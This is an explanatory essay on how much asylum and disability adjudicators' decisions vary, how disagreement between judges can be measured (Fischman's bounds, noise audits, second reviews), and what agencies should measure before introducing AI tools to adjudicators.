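# Can AI make asylum and disability decisions more consistent without hiding policy choices?

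## How asylum and disability claims are decided, and how much outcomes vary

Asylum is permission to stay in a country for people who would face persecution if they went home. Disability benefits are payments to people whose health keeps them from working. In both systems, an official called an adjudicator studies the evidence and decides whether the claim succeeds. The adjudicator may be an asylum officer, an immigration judge, a disability examiner, an administrative law judge or, in Britain, a caseworker at the Home Office (the interior ministry). Researchers have known for decades that people with similar claims get very different results depending on which adjudicator decides their case. Some agencies now give adjudicators AI models that search or summarise the file, and one hope is that these tools will reduce this variation. How much they could reduce it depends on how large it is,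 and the figures people usually quote don't measure that directly.

### Asylum in the United States

American law offers asylum to refugees, who are people with a well-founded fear of persecution in their own country. A central reason for the threat must be their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a particular social group. The fear can be well-founded even when persecution is unlikely. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, read the Supreme Court's case law as allowing a claim on perhaps a ten percent chance. An applicant who can't get asylum, for example because they applied too long after arriving, may still ask for "withholding of removal", a lesser protection that does not lead to permanent residence or citizenship. To get it, they have to show that persecution is more likely than not.

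The adjudicator must judge whether the applicant's story is true and whether, if true, it fits the definition. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues expected adjudicators to differ more over credibility, which is harder to assess and more subjective. Fitzpatrick, Cardona-Maguigad and Chen's *It's Nearly Impossible to Get Asylum in Chicago Immigration Court* describes a case from August 2026 that involved both judgments. A gay Venezuelan man testified that police officers had kidnapped and sexually assaulted him, and had sworn revenge after he reported them. The judge doubted that two officers could have ridden on a single motorcycle with their victim, and found that the documents lacked crucial details. The judge also decided that the officers, though in uniform, had acted on a personal grudge, which is a reason to deny the claim even if the whole story is true.

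An asylum claim can take two routes. Someone who comes forward voluntarily makes an "affirmative" claim to the Department of Homeland Security. Clerks assign it at random to an asylum officer in a regional office, who interviews the applicant with no government lawyer present to argue against the claim. A supervisor reviews the officer's decision. If the officer doesn't grant asylum, the case normally goes to an immigration court, where a judge hears it afresh. Someone the authorities have already detained or charged makes a "defensive" claim, which goes straight to the judge. In court, a government lawyer cross-examines the applicant and usually argues against asylum. Applicants may bring a lawyer, but the government does not provide one.

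An applicant who loses in immigration court can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, which, like the immigration courts, is part of the Justice Department. The next appeal is to a federal court of appeals, which must accept the judge's findings of fact unless any reasonable adjudicator would have to reach the opposite conclusion. The Supreme Court has taken only a handful of asylum cases. A judge's finding that an applicant is lying is therefore hard to overturn. The Board's role may shrink further. According to The Asylumist's *rumors of asylums death have been greatly somewhat slightly exaggerated* (2026), a post on an asylum lawyer's blog, the administration introduced a rule in March 2026 under which the Board would deny every appeal within two weeks unless a majority of its members voted to look more closely. As of June, a federal court was blocking the rule.

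### Disability benefits in the United States

The Social Security Administration runs two disability programmes, one for people with a sufficient work history and one for people with very low incomes. Both use the same definition for adults. The claimant must have a physical or mental impairment that has lasted or will probably last at least a year, or end in death, and that prevents any substantial paid work. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) sets out the five steps by which adjudicators apply it (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress):

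1. Does the claimant earn more than a set amount from work? If so, the claim fails.
2. Does the impairment significantly limit basic work activities, and will it last long enough? If not, the claim fails.
3. Does the impairment match an entry in the agency's list of impairments, or equal one? If so, the claim succeeds.
4. Can the claimant still do their past work? If so, the claim fails.
5. Can the claimant do other work that exists in significant numbers in the national economy? If so, the claim fails, and otherwise it succeeds.

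Steps four and five leave more to the adjudicator's discretion than the others. The share of decisions made at these two steps rose from 29% in 2000 to 49% in 2014.

A disability examiner in a state office, usually working with a medical consultant, makes the initial decision. A claimant who loses can ask for a reconsideration by someone who took no part in that decision, then for a hearing before an administrative law judge, then for review by the agency's Appeals Council. To appeal further, the claimant has to sue in federal district court. Hearing offices assign the oldest cases first and rotate them among judges, with a few exceptions such as terminal illness.

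Supervision of these adjudicators varies considerably. Taylor (2008) compares the two systems in *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*. Asylum officers work under ordinary management and need a supervisor's approval in every case. By statute, administrative law judges were exempt from performance appraisals, and an agency could remove them only for good cause after a hearing, although it could overturn their decisions. Immigration judges fell in between. They had considerable independence in practice, but much of it rested on arrangements that executive officials could change, and officials have made substantial changes since 2025.

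### How far apart adjudicators are

*Refugee Roulette*, by three law professors, is the best-known study of the variation. It draws on records from every level of the asylum system below the Supreme Court, including 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. In one regional asylum office, officers' grant rates (the share of decided claims that succeed) for Chinese applicants ranged from zero, for an officer who had decided 273 of their claims, to 68%.

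Other offices were much more consistent. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues looked at claims from countries that produce many successful applicants, and called an officer an outlier if the officer's grant rate was more than 50% above or below the office average. By that measure, 51% of officers in Region H were outliers, compared with 2% in Region D. Part of this difference arises because the measure allows a wider range of grant rates when the office average is higher. Region D's average was 62%, which allowed rates from 31% to 93%, while Region H's was 26%, which allowed only 13% to 39%. But Regions A and G had similar averages, 35% and 38%, and their outlier shares were still 6% and 35%. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues thought that training and supervisory review could well explain why some offices were more consistent. If they are right, a good part of the variation could have been avoided without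 new technology.

More recent figures for immigration judges come from *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024), by the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC). TRAC is a nonprofit project that publishes records for judges who have decided at least 100 asylum claims. In San Francisco, over fiscal years 2019 to 2024, the most lenient judge denied 1.3% of claims and the strictest denied 91.6%. That was the widest gap in the country, and some courts had much smaller gaps.

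| Immigration court | Judges | Lowest denial rate | Highest denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 50 | 1.3% | 91.6% |
| New York | 79 | 3.2% | 92.6% |
| El Paso | 5 | 14.7% | 81.0% |
| Tucson | 5 | 55.6% | 71.7% |
| Houston | 23 | 70.9% | 100.0% |
| Concord, California | 6 | 2.0% | 25.3% |

*Denial rates of individual judges, fiscal years 2019–2024, from TRAC.*

A range depends only on the two most extreme judges, so it tends to be wider in larger courts. Size isn't the only factor, since El Paso and Tucson had five judges each. For a more typical court, TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* (2016) gives a median gap of about 57 points between the strictest and most lenient judges.

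Disability hearings show a similar spread. SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) covers the 1,062 judges who each disposed of more than 200 cases in fiscal 2023. On average they allowed 57% of claims, but individual allowance rates (the disability term for grant rates) ran from 6% to 95%. One hearing office had a judge who allowed 91% and another who allowed 21%. The auditors interviewed 27 people in hearing offices about the reasons, and 12 said that judges could interpret the evidence in the same case differently. Others said that claimants differ, because people with better access to healthcare bring more medical records and areas with heavy industry produce more physical injuries, which are easier to prove. The Appeals Council considered the outlying judges' decisions generally accurate.

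### Why raw gaps mislead

Those interviews point to a problem with comparing grant rates. Suppose two judges in different cities would decide every claim the same way. Both grant 70% of claims from country A, where persecution is common, and 10% of claims from country B, where it is rare. If one judge's cases are 80% from A and 20% from B, and the other's are the reverse, their grant rates will be 58% and 22%, a 36-point gap that comes entirely from the mix of cases.

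Real caseloads differ in ways that affect outcomes. Applicants file near where they live, and people from one country tend to settle near each other, so Indian applicants have gone mainly to San Francisco and New York and Cubans to Florida. TRAC notes that nationality has a strong bearing on success. In GAO's *Asylum* (2016), applicants with lawyers won affirmative claims at 3.1 times the rate of those without, and defensive claims at 1.8 times, though lawyers may also pick the stronger cases. Some judges hear mostly detained applicants, who have a harder time finding lawyers and evidence. When GAO adjusted for nine such factors in a 2008 study, affirmative applicants in San Francisco were still 12 times as likely to win as those in Atlanta. But claims in different cities can also differ in ways that no database records.

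Comparisons within one court are much more reliable, provided the court assigns cases without regard to their merits. Over a few hundred cases, each judge should then receive about the same mix of strong and weak claims, even in ways nobody recorded. Luck also can't produce gaps as large as San Francisco's. If fifty judges each decided 100 claims, and every claim had an even chance of being granted, luck alone would put roughly 22 percentage points between the highest and lowest grant rates. Even with random assignment, some comparisons can mislead, because some judges work on specialised dockets and TRAC's six-year windows can include one judge who sat mostly in generous years and another who sat mostly in strict years.

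GAO's 2017 disability study adjusted for some of the other factors that could affect outcomes. It used about 3.3 million hearing decisions from fiscal years 2007 to 2015, limited to cases that the agency should have assigned to judges at random. Its model controlled for the claimant's age and impairment, the judge's experience, the hearing office, local unemployment and other factors. The study estimated that a judge at the 5th percentile of generosity would allow a claim with average characteristics 42% of the time, while a judge at the 95th percentile would allow it 88% of the time, a gap of 46 percentage points. The raw gap between such judges was about 55 points, so the adjustment removed only about nine. Even between the 25th and 75th percentiles, the estimated gap was 20 points.

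The agency's data did not measure how severe each impairment was or how much work the claimant could still do, the facts that should decide the case, so GAO relied on random assignment to even those out across judges. For asylum, the 2016 study applied a similar method to decisions from May 2007 to fiscal 2014. It estimated that the grant rate for the same representative applicant would vary by 47 percentage points for affirmative claims and 57 for defensive claims, depending on the judge. GAO could not control for the merits of individual asylum claims, but gaps this large, in two systems with different law and different kinds of judge, are hard to attribute to missing variables. A gap in grant rates sets only a lower bound on how often judges would disagree on the same cases, because two judges who each grant half their claims may be granting different halves.

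### The asylum bench since 2025

The immigration bench has changed greatly since the period covered by the asylum figures above. In June 2026 immigration judges granted 5.5% of asylum claims and denied 94.1%, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). The grant rate had been over 50% earlier in President Biden's term, and it began falling well before he left office. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) puts it at 38.2% in August 2024 and 19.2% a year later, with no visible break when the administration changed. Fitzpatrick and colleagues put the national approval rate for 2026 at 2.1%, most likely because the two counts differ in what they treat as a decision.

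Over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, 279 immigration judges were fired or resigned, equal to about 38% of the 735 on the bench at the end of fiscal 2024. The Justice Department hired 312 new judges in fiscal 2026 and had 753 by the end of that year, according to *Immigration Judge (IJ) Hiring* (2026) from its Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), which runs the courts. TRAC found 743 judges deciding asylum cases that year, of whom only 322 had served before President Trump took office.

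New judges account for only part of the fall. TRAC also followed the 130 judges who decided asylum claims throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and the increase averaged 33 percentage points. Arwen Swink, a judge whom the department fired from the San Francisco court, offers one explanation in OPB's *U.S. has a quarter fewer immigration judges* (2026). Swink says the dismissals are a message to every remaining judge to apply the law as the administration interprets it. The department responds that the courts ran a de facto amnesty under Biden and are now following the law.

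Both accounts are about the judges, but the cases changed too. The Asylumist gives most weight to two measures aimed at people who arrived at the Mexican border. One, from the Biden years, barred asylum for most people who crossed without an appointment between May 2023 and May 2025, until a federal court struck it down in May 2026. The other lets judges order applicants deported to a third country, often with no hearing on the merits of the claim. Many weak claims from earlier arrivals are also only now reaching a hearing. No published data separate denials under the border rules from denials on the merits, so nobody can say how much each cause contributed to the fall. The courts may still undo some of it. *Trump effectively ended asylum* (Romo, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court will soon consider whether some of the administration's changes deny people due process. For now, grant rates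 are a poor baseline, because if the immigration courts had adopted an AI tool in 2024, a simple before-and-after comparison would have made its effect look enormous.

### Consistency and accuracy

When it announced its fiscal 2026 results, EOIR (2026) said its judges were committed to hearing cases "fairly, expeditiously, and uniformly". Outcomes may be uniform, because they can't vary much from judge to judge when judges deny 94% of claims.

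Whether the denials are right is a separate question. A group of adjudicators is consistent if any two of them would decide the same case the same way, and accurate if they make the decisions the law requires. When the law requires a single answer and two adjudicators disagree, one of them must be wrong, so inconsistency can be evidence of error. But consistency doesn't show that decisions are accurate, because adjudicators who agree may be making the same mistake.

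Judges can decide asylum claims consistently and all be wrong if they share a mistake about the law. Suppose every judge in a court believes an applicant must show that persecution is more likely than not. That is the test for withholding of removal, while asylum requires only a well-founded fear. If an applicant faced a one-in-four chance of imprisonment for her politics, each judge would believe her, put the risk at 25%, and deny the claim. A study of that court would find perfect agreement on the wrong result. The mistake is realistic, since the US government argued for the stricter test until the Supreme Court rejected it in 1987, in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca*.

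## Measuring how often two adjudicators would disagree

An agency that wants to reduce inconsistency needs to know the probability that two adjudicators would decide the same case differently. This is hard to observe because usually only one of them decides it. *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman 2014) works out how much grant rates reveal about this probability. A gap in grant rates sets only a lower bound on disagreement, so even judges with identical rates may disagree often. Two judges who each grant 50% of claims would never disagree if they granted the same half, would always disagree if they granted opposite halves, and would disagree half the time if they were both tossing coins.

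### What grant rates can establish

Suppose one judge would grant a share *p* of some set of cases and a second judge would grant a share *q* of the same set. Call the share that both would grant *b*. The first judge alone grants *p* − *b*, the second alone grants *q* − *b*, and they disagree on the sum of the two:

disagreement = *p* + *q* − 2*b*

Court records give *p* and *q* but not *b*. Still, *b* has limits. It can't be larger than the smaller of the two grant rates, which means the judges must disagree on at least the difference between their rates. It also can't be negative, so they disagree on at most *p* + *q*. If the two rates add up to more than 100%, some of their grants have to overlap, and the maximum becomes 2 − *p* − *q*. Together:

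|*p* − *q*| ≤ disagreement ≤ min(*p* + *q*, 2 − *p* − *q*)

Two judges with grant rates of 20% and 35% would therefore disagree on between 15% and 55% of cases. They disagree on 15% if the lenient judge grants every claim the strict judge grants, plus some others, and on 55% if no claim would succeed before both. The conference draft of Fischman's article gives 45% as the upper figure for this example, but that is the share of cases both judges would deny when they disagree on 55%.

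The lower bound equals the true disagreement rate only if the judges rank the cases in the same order and differ in where they draw the line. Fischman checked how close two Supreme Court justices come to this, using their recorded votes on the same cases. From 2000 to 2009, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. With those rates, they could have disagreed in 33% to 91% of cases, and they actually disagreed in 41%.

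That is fairly near the bottom of the range, but the same may not be true of asylum judges. If the strongest and weakest cases drop out before a judge sees them, judges can broadly agree on what a good case looks like and still disagree about most of the remaining cases. Something like this happens with affirmative asylum claims, because asylum officers grant the ones they find convincing and the court hears the rest.

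To measure inconsistency for a whole court, Fischman averages over all pairs of judges. He applies this method to 2,593 affirmative claims by Chinese applicants that the New York immigration court decided in 2003. Limiting the sample to one court, one year and one nationality makes it more likely that the judges had comparable caseloads. Their grant rates ranged from 2% to 89%, and average inconsistency was between 28.8% and 51.7%. TRAC's *Nationality and Court-by-Court Disparity in Asylum Decisions* shows a similar spread across 24,164 Chinese claims in New York, with denial rates from 7.3% to 92.8%.

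A rough calculation supports the lower figure. Numbers spread evenly over a range differ by a third of that range on average, and a third of 87 points is 29. The upper figure rules out almost nothing, since a court of thirty judges that split fifteen to fifteen on every case would also score 51.7%. The lower figure is more useful because it means that if the court had given each claim to a different judge, at least about 29% would have ended differently. These numbers come from the conference draft, where Fischman also mentions an uncorrected problem with the confidence intervals that probably matters little. They are worth checking against the 2014 article before relying on them.

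Such a wide range is a serious problem for evaluating reforms. If managers had pressed every judge in New York to grant exactly 45% of claims, the lower bound would have dropped to zero, while the upper bound would have stayed near 50%. The published tables would no longer have shown gaps between judges, but the judges might still have disagreed as often as before.

### How low grant rates create agreement

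By the same arithmetic, a court that denies nearly every claim looks consistent. If every immigration judge granted exactly 5.5% of asylum claims, the national average that TRAC reported for June 2026, any two judges could disagree on at most 11% of cases (5.5% plus 5.5%), whether or not their decisions were right. If they picked their 5.5% by lottery, without reading any evidence, they would disagree on 10.4% of cases. Real judges' grant rates vary around the average, so two judges who grant more claims could disagree more often.

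Judges with similar denial rates can still disagree often about which claims to deny. In TRAC's 2016 figures, two judges in Lumpkin, Georgia, denied 95.8% and 96.3% of asylum claims, and three judges in Tacoma, Washington, denied between 71.3% and 73.2%. The Lumpkin judges can't have disagreed on more than 7.9% of cases, because they granted so few. The strictest and most lenient judges in Tacoma could have disagreed on as many as 55.5%.

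When grants are rare, it also helps to measure the share of one judge's grants that another judge would deny. Under the lottery, that share is 94.5%, which makes the arbitrariness obvious in a way that "90% agreement" does not.

### Three kinds of noise

Some kinds of disagreement don't show up in grant rates at all. In their 2021 book *Noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgments of the same case, and divide it into three kinds.

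- **Level noise** is a difference in average severity. One judge grants 60% of claims and another, with the same mix of cases, grants 30%.
- **Pattern noise** is a difference in how judges respond to particular cases. One is receptive to claims of religious persecution and sceptical of political ones, and another is the reverse, though both may grant 45% overall.
- **Occasion noise** is a difference between a judge and the same judge on another day. A claim that would have succeeded on Tuesday morning fails on Friday afternoon.

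Where the judgment is a number, such as a percentage of remaining work capacity, the three variances add up to the total. The split is less exact for yes-or-no decisions, but the distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Hardly anyone would defend a decision that the same official would have decided the other way two days later. A stable difference in severity between officials may reflect a considered view about how much benefit of the doubt to give an applicant, so it is harder to say whether an agency should remove it.

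Overall grant rates measure only level noise, the differences in how lenient judges are on average. Over several hundred cases, a judge's good and bad days average out, as does a tendency to be lenient on some types of claim and strict on others.

### Grouping similar cases

The easiest improvement is to calculate the bounds separately for groups of similar cases and average them, weighting each group by its size. Fischman shows that this never widens the range, and it can make it much narrower.

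Suppose two judges each grant 50% of claims, and half the claims come from country A and half from country B. Without grouping, the judges could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 100% of cases. If both grant 90% of claims from A and 10% from B, they can disagree on at most 20% of cases in each group, and therefore at most 20% overall. If the second judge instead grants 10% from A and 90% from B, they must disagree on at least 80%. Grouping claims by country reveals this pattern noise even though the overall grant rates are the same in both situations.

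Grouping cases reveals only the disagreements that follow the groups. If judges differ over how to treat late-filed evidence and the database doesn't record when evidence arrived, grouping won't reveal that difference. Finer groups also contain fewer cases, which makes it easier to mistake chance for disagreement. If two judges would each grant half of a certain type of claim and each has decided 25 of them, their grant rates will differ by about 11 percentage points on average by chance alone. Fischman corrects for this bias but warns that the correction may fall short in small samples.

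### Having several adjudicators read the same files

The direct method is to give the same files to several adjudicators, have them decide independently, and count the disagreements. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this a noise audit. *Judicial Errors* (Norris, 2017) describes an early example, a 1974 study in which Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave identical cases to 50 federal district judges and asked what sentence each would impose. The sentences varied widely. The few judges who were always harsh or always lenient accounted for only a minor part of the variation, so comparing judges' average sentences would have missed most of it.

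Disability researchers have done more to measure disagreement between adjudicators than asylum researchers have. According to *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting*, a review of 23 studies from 12 countries found that experts' judgments of work capacity had only low to fair reproducibility. *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* (Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues, 2019) reports two studies of whether psychiatrists agree about the same claimants. *Functional Interviewing Was Associated With Improved Agreement Among Expert Psychiatrists* reports that training psychiatrists to ask about specific work activities did not solve the problem, partly because in one of the studies they barely asked such questions. Psychiatrists agreed more about claimants whose interviews had covered more of those topics, but this is a correlation,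 and some claimants may be easier both to interview and to assess.

In the American disability system, GAO found in 1997 that administrative law judges were far more likely than state examiners to conclude that a claimant couldn't work, even when both had reviewed the same evidence. They disagreed largely about what the claimant could still do.

Such studies may report reliability or agreement, and readers need to know which, because agreement is what matters for benefit decisions. "Reliability" usually means how well the raters tell claimants apart, and "agreement" means how close their ratings are. If one doctor always puts work capacity 20 points below another, the two will rank claimants identically, and some measures of reliability will be perfect. But a claimant near the cut-off will qualify for benefits under one doctor's rating but not the other's.

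The usual objection to noise audits is that reading a file for a study isn't like deciding a case. Fischman notes that in a study no advocates argue, the judge doesn't have to write an opinion, and nobody's life depends on the answer. Judges may also refuse to take part if they suspect the results will support reforms they dislike. Fischman considers sentencing councils more credible. In these, several judges independently recommended a sentence for a real offender before discussing it.

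An audit based on finished files also misses some disagreement, because the original adjudicator chose which questions to ask and so helped to produce the evidence. Two judges who agree about a transcript might have drawn out quite different testimony had each held the hearing. Recordings of hearings don't solve this problem, though they do let reviewers hear how the applicant answered.

### Using a second review

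Some systems already have two judges look at the same case. Norris used one of them, the Federal Court of Canada's review of refugee status refusals, to separate leniency from inconsistency. One judge reads the papers and decides whether the applicant has an arguable case. If so, the case goes to a full hearing, usually before a different judge. The court assigns judges more or less at random in both rounds. First-round judges approved 14% of cases, and 44% of those succeeded in the second round.

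Two first-round judges who each let through 15% of applicants are equally lenient, but if one judge's picks win more often before the second-round judges, that judge is better at spotting the cases that colleagues consider strong. Among judges who let through about 15%, the later success rate ranged from 38% to 48%. Norris's model uses differences like these to estimate each judge's threshold, meaning how strong a case must look before the judge lets it through, and the size of the judge's errors in perceiving that strength.

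Judges with nearly the same first-round approval rate disagreed on 13.2% of all cases. Because approvals were so rare, a colleague of equal severity would have rejected 57.6% of the cases a judge approved. Norris (2018), in *Three Essays in Applied Microeconomics*, places the result roughly halfway between perfect consistency and flipping coins. Across all pairs of judges, including those of different severity, the disagreement rate was 23.1%. Fischman's lower bound, which uses only the judges' approval rates, would have been 8% in this court, missing about two-thirds of the disagreement.

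These estimates depend on strong assumptions. Norris reaches the 13.2% figure by assuming that different judges' misreadings of a case are unrelated. Without that assumption, Norris can say only that the figure is at least 3.6%. The model reduces the strength of a case to a single number, in effect the judges' average view, so a judge who noticed something that all the others overlooked would count as inconsistent. The court was also deciding whether the refusal had been reasonable, not whether the applicant was a refugee.

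Norris also tried to find out whether the disagreement was pattern noise or occasion noise. If judges had lasting differences in outlook, pairs with similar outlooks should agree unusually often. No such pairs stood out, and Norris concludes that most of the disagreement comes from misjudging individual cases. However, the test can't detect a quirk unique to one judge, and Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein think that much pattern noise is of this kind. Separating the two properly requires showing the same judge the same case twice.

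American immigration appeals can't easily replace the Canadian system for measuring disagreement between judges. In Canada, every case that the first judge approves goes to a second one, but in the United States the losing side has to appeal, and whether an applicant does so depends partly on the judge. *Immigration appeals process lacks consistency, fairness, research shows* (Parker, 2015) describes research by David Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford. Harsh judges tend to order deportation quickly, before people have found a lawyer, and people without lawyers rarely appeal. Hausman tracked judges' decisions in more than two million cases and found that, among people the government had not detained, judges who ordered deportation up to three times as often as their colleagues were no more likely to be reversed (Stanford News, 2015). A low reversal rate may therefore mean only that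 the doubtful decisions never reached the appeal board.

| Method | Level noise | Pattern noise | Occasion noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grant rates, with random assignment | Detects | Misses | Misses |
| Grant rates within groups of similar cases | Detects | Detects patterns that follow the groups | Misses |
| Norris's use of a second review | Detects | Detects, mixed with occasion noise | Detects, mixed with pattern noise |
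| Several adjudicators read each file once | Detects | Detects, mixed with occasion noise | Detects, mixed with pattern noise |
| The same, with some files read twice by the same person | Detects | Detects separately | Detects separately |

### What to measure before buying a tool

An agency should run a noise audit before it introduces an AI tool, because once adjudicators have worked with the tool for a year, it is hard to find out how they would have decided without it. Many agencies would have little existing measurement to build on. In 2017 GAO found that the Social Security Administration had no performance measures for its efforts to monitor the accuracy and consistency of hearing decisions.

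The core of the audit is a random sample of recent files, each read by two adjudicators who don't know the original outcome or each other's answer. With 400 files and a true disagreement rate of 25%, the estimate would usually fall within about four percentage points of the true rate. The sample should include claims that applicants abandoned or withdrew. Fischman found that New York applicants were more likely to give up when they were assigned a strict judge, so leaving those cases out would hide part of the judge's effect. At today's asylum grant rate, a random sample of 400 would contain only about 22 granted claims. When grants are that rare, the agency should include more of them and then weight the results back to the real proportions.

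A smaller set of files should go to every adjudicator. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* describes a German-style peer review of doctors' reports on disability claimants that used both designs. All the reviewers rated 20 of the reports, and another 240 were rated by two reviewers each.

Having all the adjudicators read some of the same files shows how each one differs from the group, while assigning other files to only two people covers a wider variety of cases for the same effort. Some adjudicators should also get a few of their own files again several months later, with the names changed, which is the only way to measure occasion noise (how much one person's judgment of the same case varies from one time to another).

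Readers should record their findings on each issue as well as the result. In an asylum case, these findings include whether they believed the applicant, how large they thought the risk was, and whether they linked it to a protected ground. In a disability case, they should record the step at which the claim succeeded or failed. Two people can deny the same claim for incompatible reasons, so a tool that changes how they see one issue could lead them to different results.

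The agency also needs to know how experienced its adjudicators are. Norris found that judges became much more consistent with experience, with the largest gains in the first year. Because so many immigration judges are new, courts that adopted a tool now and measured consistency again a year later would probably see an improvement even if the tool did nothing. The agency could measure how much of the improvement would have happened anyway by tracking a group of adjudicators who work without the tool over the same period.

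Finally, the audit should test a cheaper remedy alongside current practice, such as a better form or a fixed list of interview questions. Disability evaluations that used structured procedures and structured outcome measures were more reproducible than others, according to *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting*. If the cheaper remedy removes much of the disagreement, the agency should compare the AI tool with that remedy rather than with current practice.

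## Separating mistakes from questions the law leaves open

When two adjudicators disagree about a case, either the law requires one result and one of them is wrong, or the law permits both results. Training and closer review can reduce mistakes, but where the law permits either result, reducing disagreement means choosing whose view will prevail. Fischman calls the share of wrong decisions the error rate, and the share of cases with no single required result the rate of indeterminacy. Grant rates don't determine either rate, but they rule out some combinations of the two.

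### The indeterminacy-error curve

If the law requires a grant in 30% of a court's cases, permits either result in 20%, and requires a denial in the other 50%, a judge who makes no mistakes will grant between 30% and 50% of claims, depending on how they decide the cases where either result is allowed. A judge who grants only 10% must have wrongly denied at least 20% of the caseload, and a judge who grants 60% must have wrongly granted at least 10%. A judge who grants 40% might have made no mistakes, or might have made many by granting the wrong claims.

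More generally, let *g* be the share of cases in which the law requires a grant, *i* the share that are indeterminate, and *r* a judge's grant rate. The judge's error rate must be at least:

- *g* − *r*, if *r* is below *g*
- *r* − (*g* + *i*), if *r* is above *g* + *i*
- zero, if *r* is in between

Fischman averages these minimums across the judges, weighted by caseload, to get a minimum error rate for the whole court. Because *g* is unknown, he tries every possible value and keeps the one that gives the lowest result. Repeating this for every value of *i* produces the indeterminacy-error curve. The court's true position must lie on or above the curve.

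Fischman imagines a court of seven judges with equal caseloads, who grant 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of claims. If every case has one right answer, the lowest possible error rate occurs when the correct grant rate is 30%, the middle judge's rate. The judges' rates differ from 30% by an average of 12.9 percentage points, so at least 12.9% of decisions are wrong. If 20% of cases are indeterminate, the acceptable range of grant rates could run from 20% to 40%. Three judges would still fall outside it, by 10, 10 and 20 points, and the minimum error rate would drop to 5.7%. For all seven to fall within the range, it would have to run from 10% to 60%, so half the cases would have to be indeterminate.

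Fischman then applies the method to New York's Chinese asylum claims from 2003.

| If this share of cases is indeterminate | At least this share of decisions is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 84% | 0% |

The bottom row is based on the most extreme judges, who granted 2% and 89% of claims. That gap is 87 points, and the row's figure is slightly lower, probably because it was corrected for chance. If none of these judges ever made a mistake, the law can have settled at most 16% of the claims.

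Values between the rows can be estimated roughly. If 10% of cases are indeterminate, the acceptable range extends five points either side of its midpoint, so it can lower the minimum error rate by at most five points, to 15%. It therefore can't be true both that 90% of these claims had a clear answer and that the judges got 95% of their decisions right.

The true error rate could be much higher than the minimum. The two are equal only if the judges rank the cases in the same order and the judges inside the acceptable range never make a mistake. When judges' grant rates are all alike, the minimum is zero, so the method is of little use in courts that deny nearly every claim. It also counts only wrong results, so it leaves out cases in which a judge correctly denies a weak claim but for a terrible reason.

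### Why more data won't settle it

Better data can raise the curve by revealing disagreements that grant rates hide, but no dataset can show where on or above the curve a court is. Suppose ten judges read the same file and five of them grant the claim. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that even hard cases have right answers, so a follower of Dworkin would count five mistakes. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described law as a prediction of what courts will do, and on that view it is hard to see how any of the ten could be wrong. Asking another hundred judges would estimate the split more precisely, but followers of Dworkin and Holmes could both accept that estimate without changing their minds, because they disagree about what counts as law.

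Progress therefore requires an assumption about the law. Fischman discusses one that would settle only the near-unanimous cases: when nearly all judges would decide a case the same way, their answer is correct. Even this assumption has a counterexample in asylum law. Until 1987, the government defended a stricter test of persecution. The immigration judge and the Board of Immigration Appeals both applied it to Luz Marina Cardoza-Fonseca, and the Supreme Court held that both were wrong.

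### What a high "agree rate" shows

An appeal body may not be able to sort mistakes from permissible differences. The SSA Office of the Inspector General reviewed 24 disability judges with extreme allowance rates in fiscal 2023, twelve who allowed 88% to 95% of claims and twelve who allowed 6% to 21%. Most had an "agree rate" above 70% at the Appeals Council, and the auditors concluded that an extreme allowance rate does not by itself indicate wrong decisions.

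The agree rate measures how often the Council finds that a decision is supported by substantial evidence and contains no legal error or abuse of discretion that would justify reversing it or sending it back. Substantial evidence is a low bar, requiring only enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if the reviewer would have reached a different one. The Council can therefore agree with two judges who decide the same claim in opposite ways.

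Two judges could both do well on this test and still disagree on most cases. In the hearing office where one judge allowed 91% of claims and another allowed 21%, the two would have disagreed on at least 70% of cases if they received similar ones. By Fischman's method, either at least 70% of the cases were indeterminate or some of the decisions were wrong. If every case had a single right answer, the judges' average error rate was at least 35%. Even if both judges had high agree rates, we couldn't tell from those rates whether the cases were indeterminate or some decisions were wrong.

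Some of the agree rates are also based on very few decisions. The Council reviewed between 2 and 159 decisions for each of the 24 judges, and with two decisions the only possible rates are 0%, 50% and 100%. The rates also depend on which decisions the Council reviewed. Claimants appeal when they lose, and the judge in Greensboro who allowed 95% of claims issued only about 13 denials in 244 decisions. Unless the Council itself selects favourable decisions to review, a generous judge's agree rate provides almost no information about the allowances, which are the decisions most open to question.

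The agency examined twelve of the 24 judges more closely, reviewing 35 to 61 decisions by each, both favourable and unfavourable. The reviewers identified incomplete records, failures to fully evaluate evidence and findings not supported by substantial evidence. The auditors did not check whether the reviewers were right. Still, the reviews make it hard to treat the agree rates as proof that these judges were merely exercising permissible discretion.

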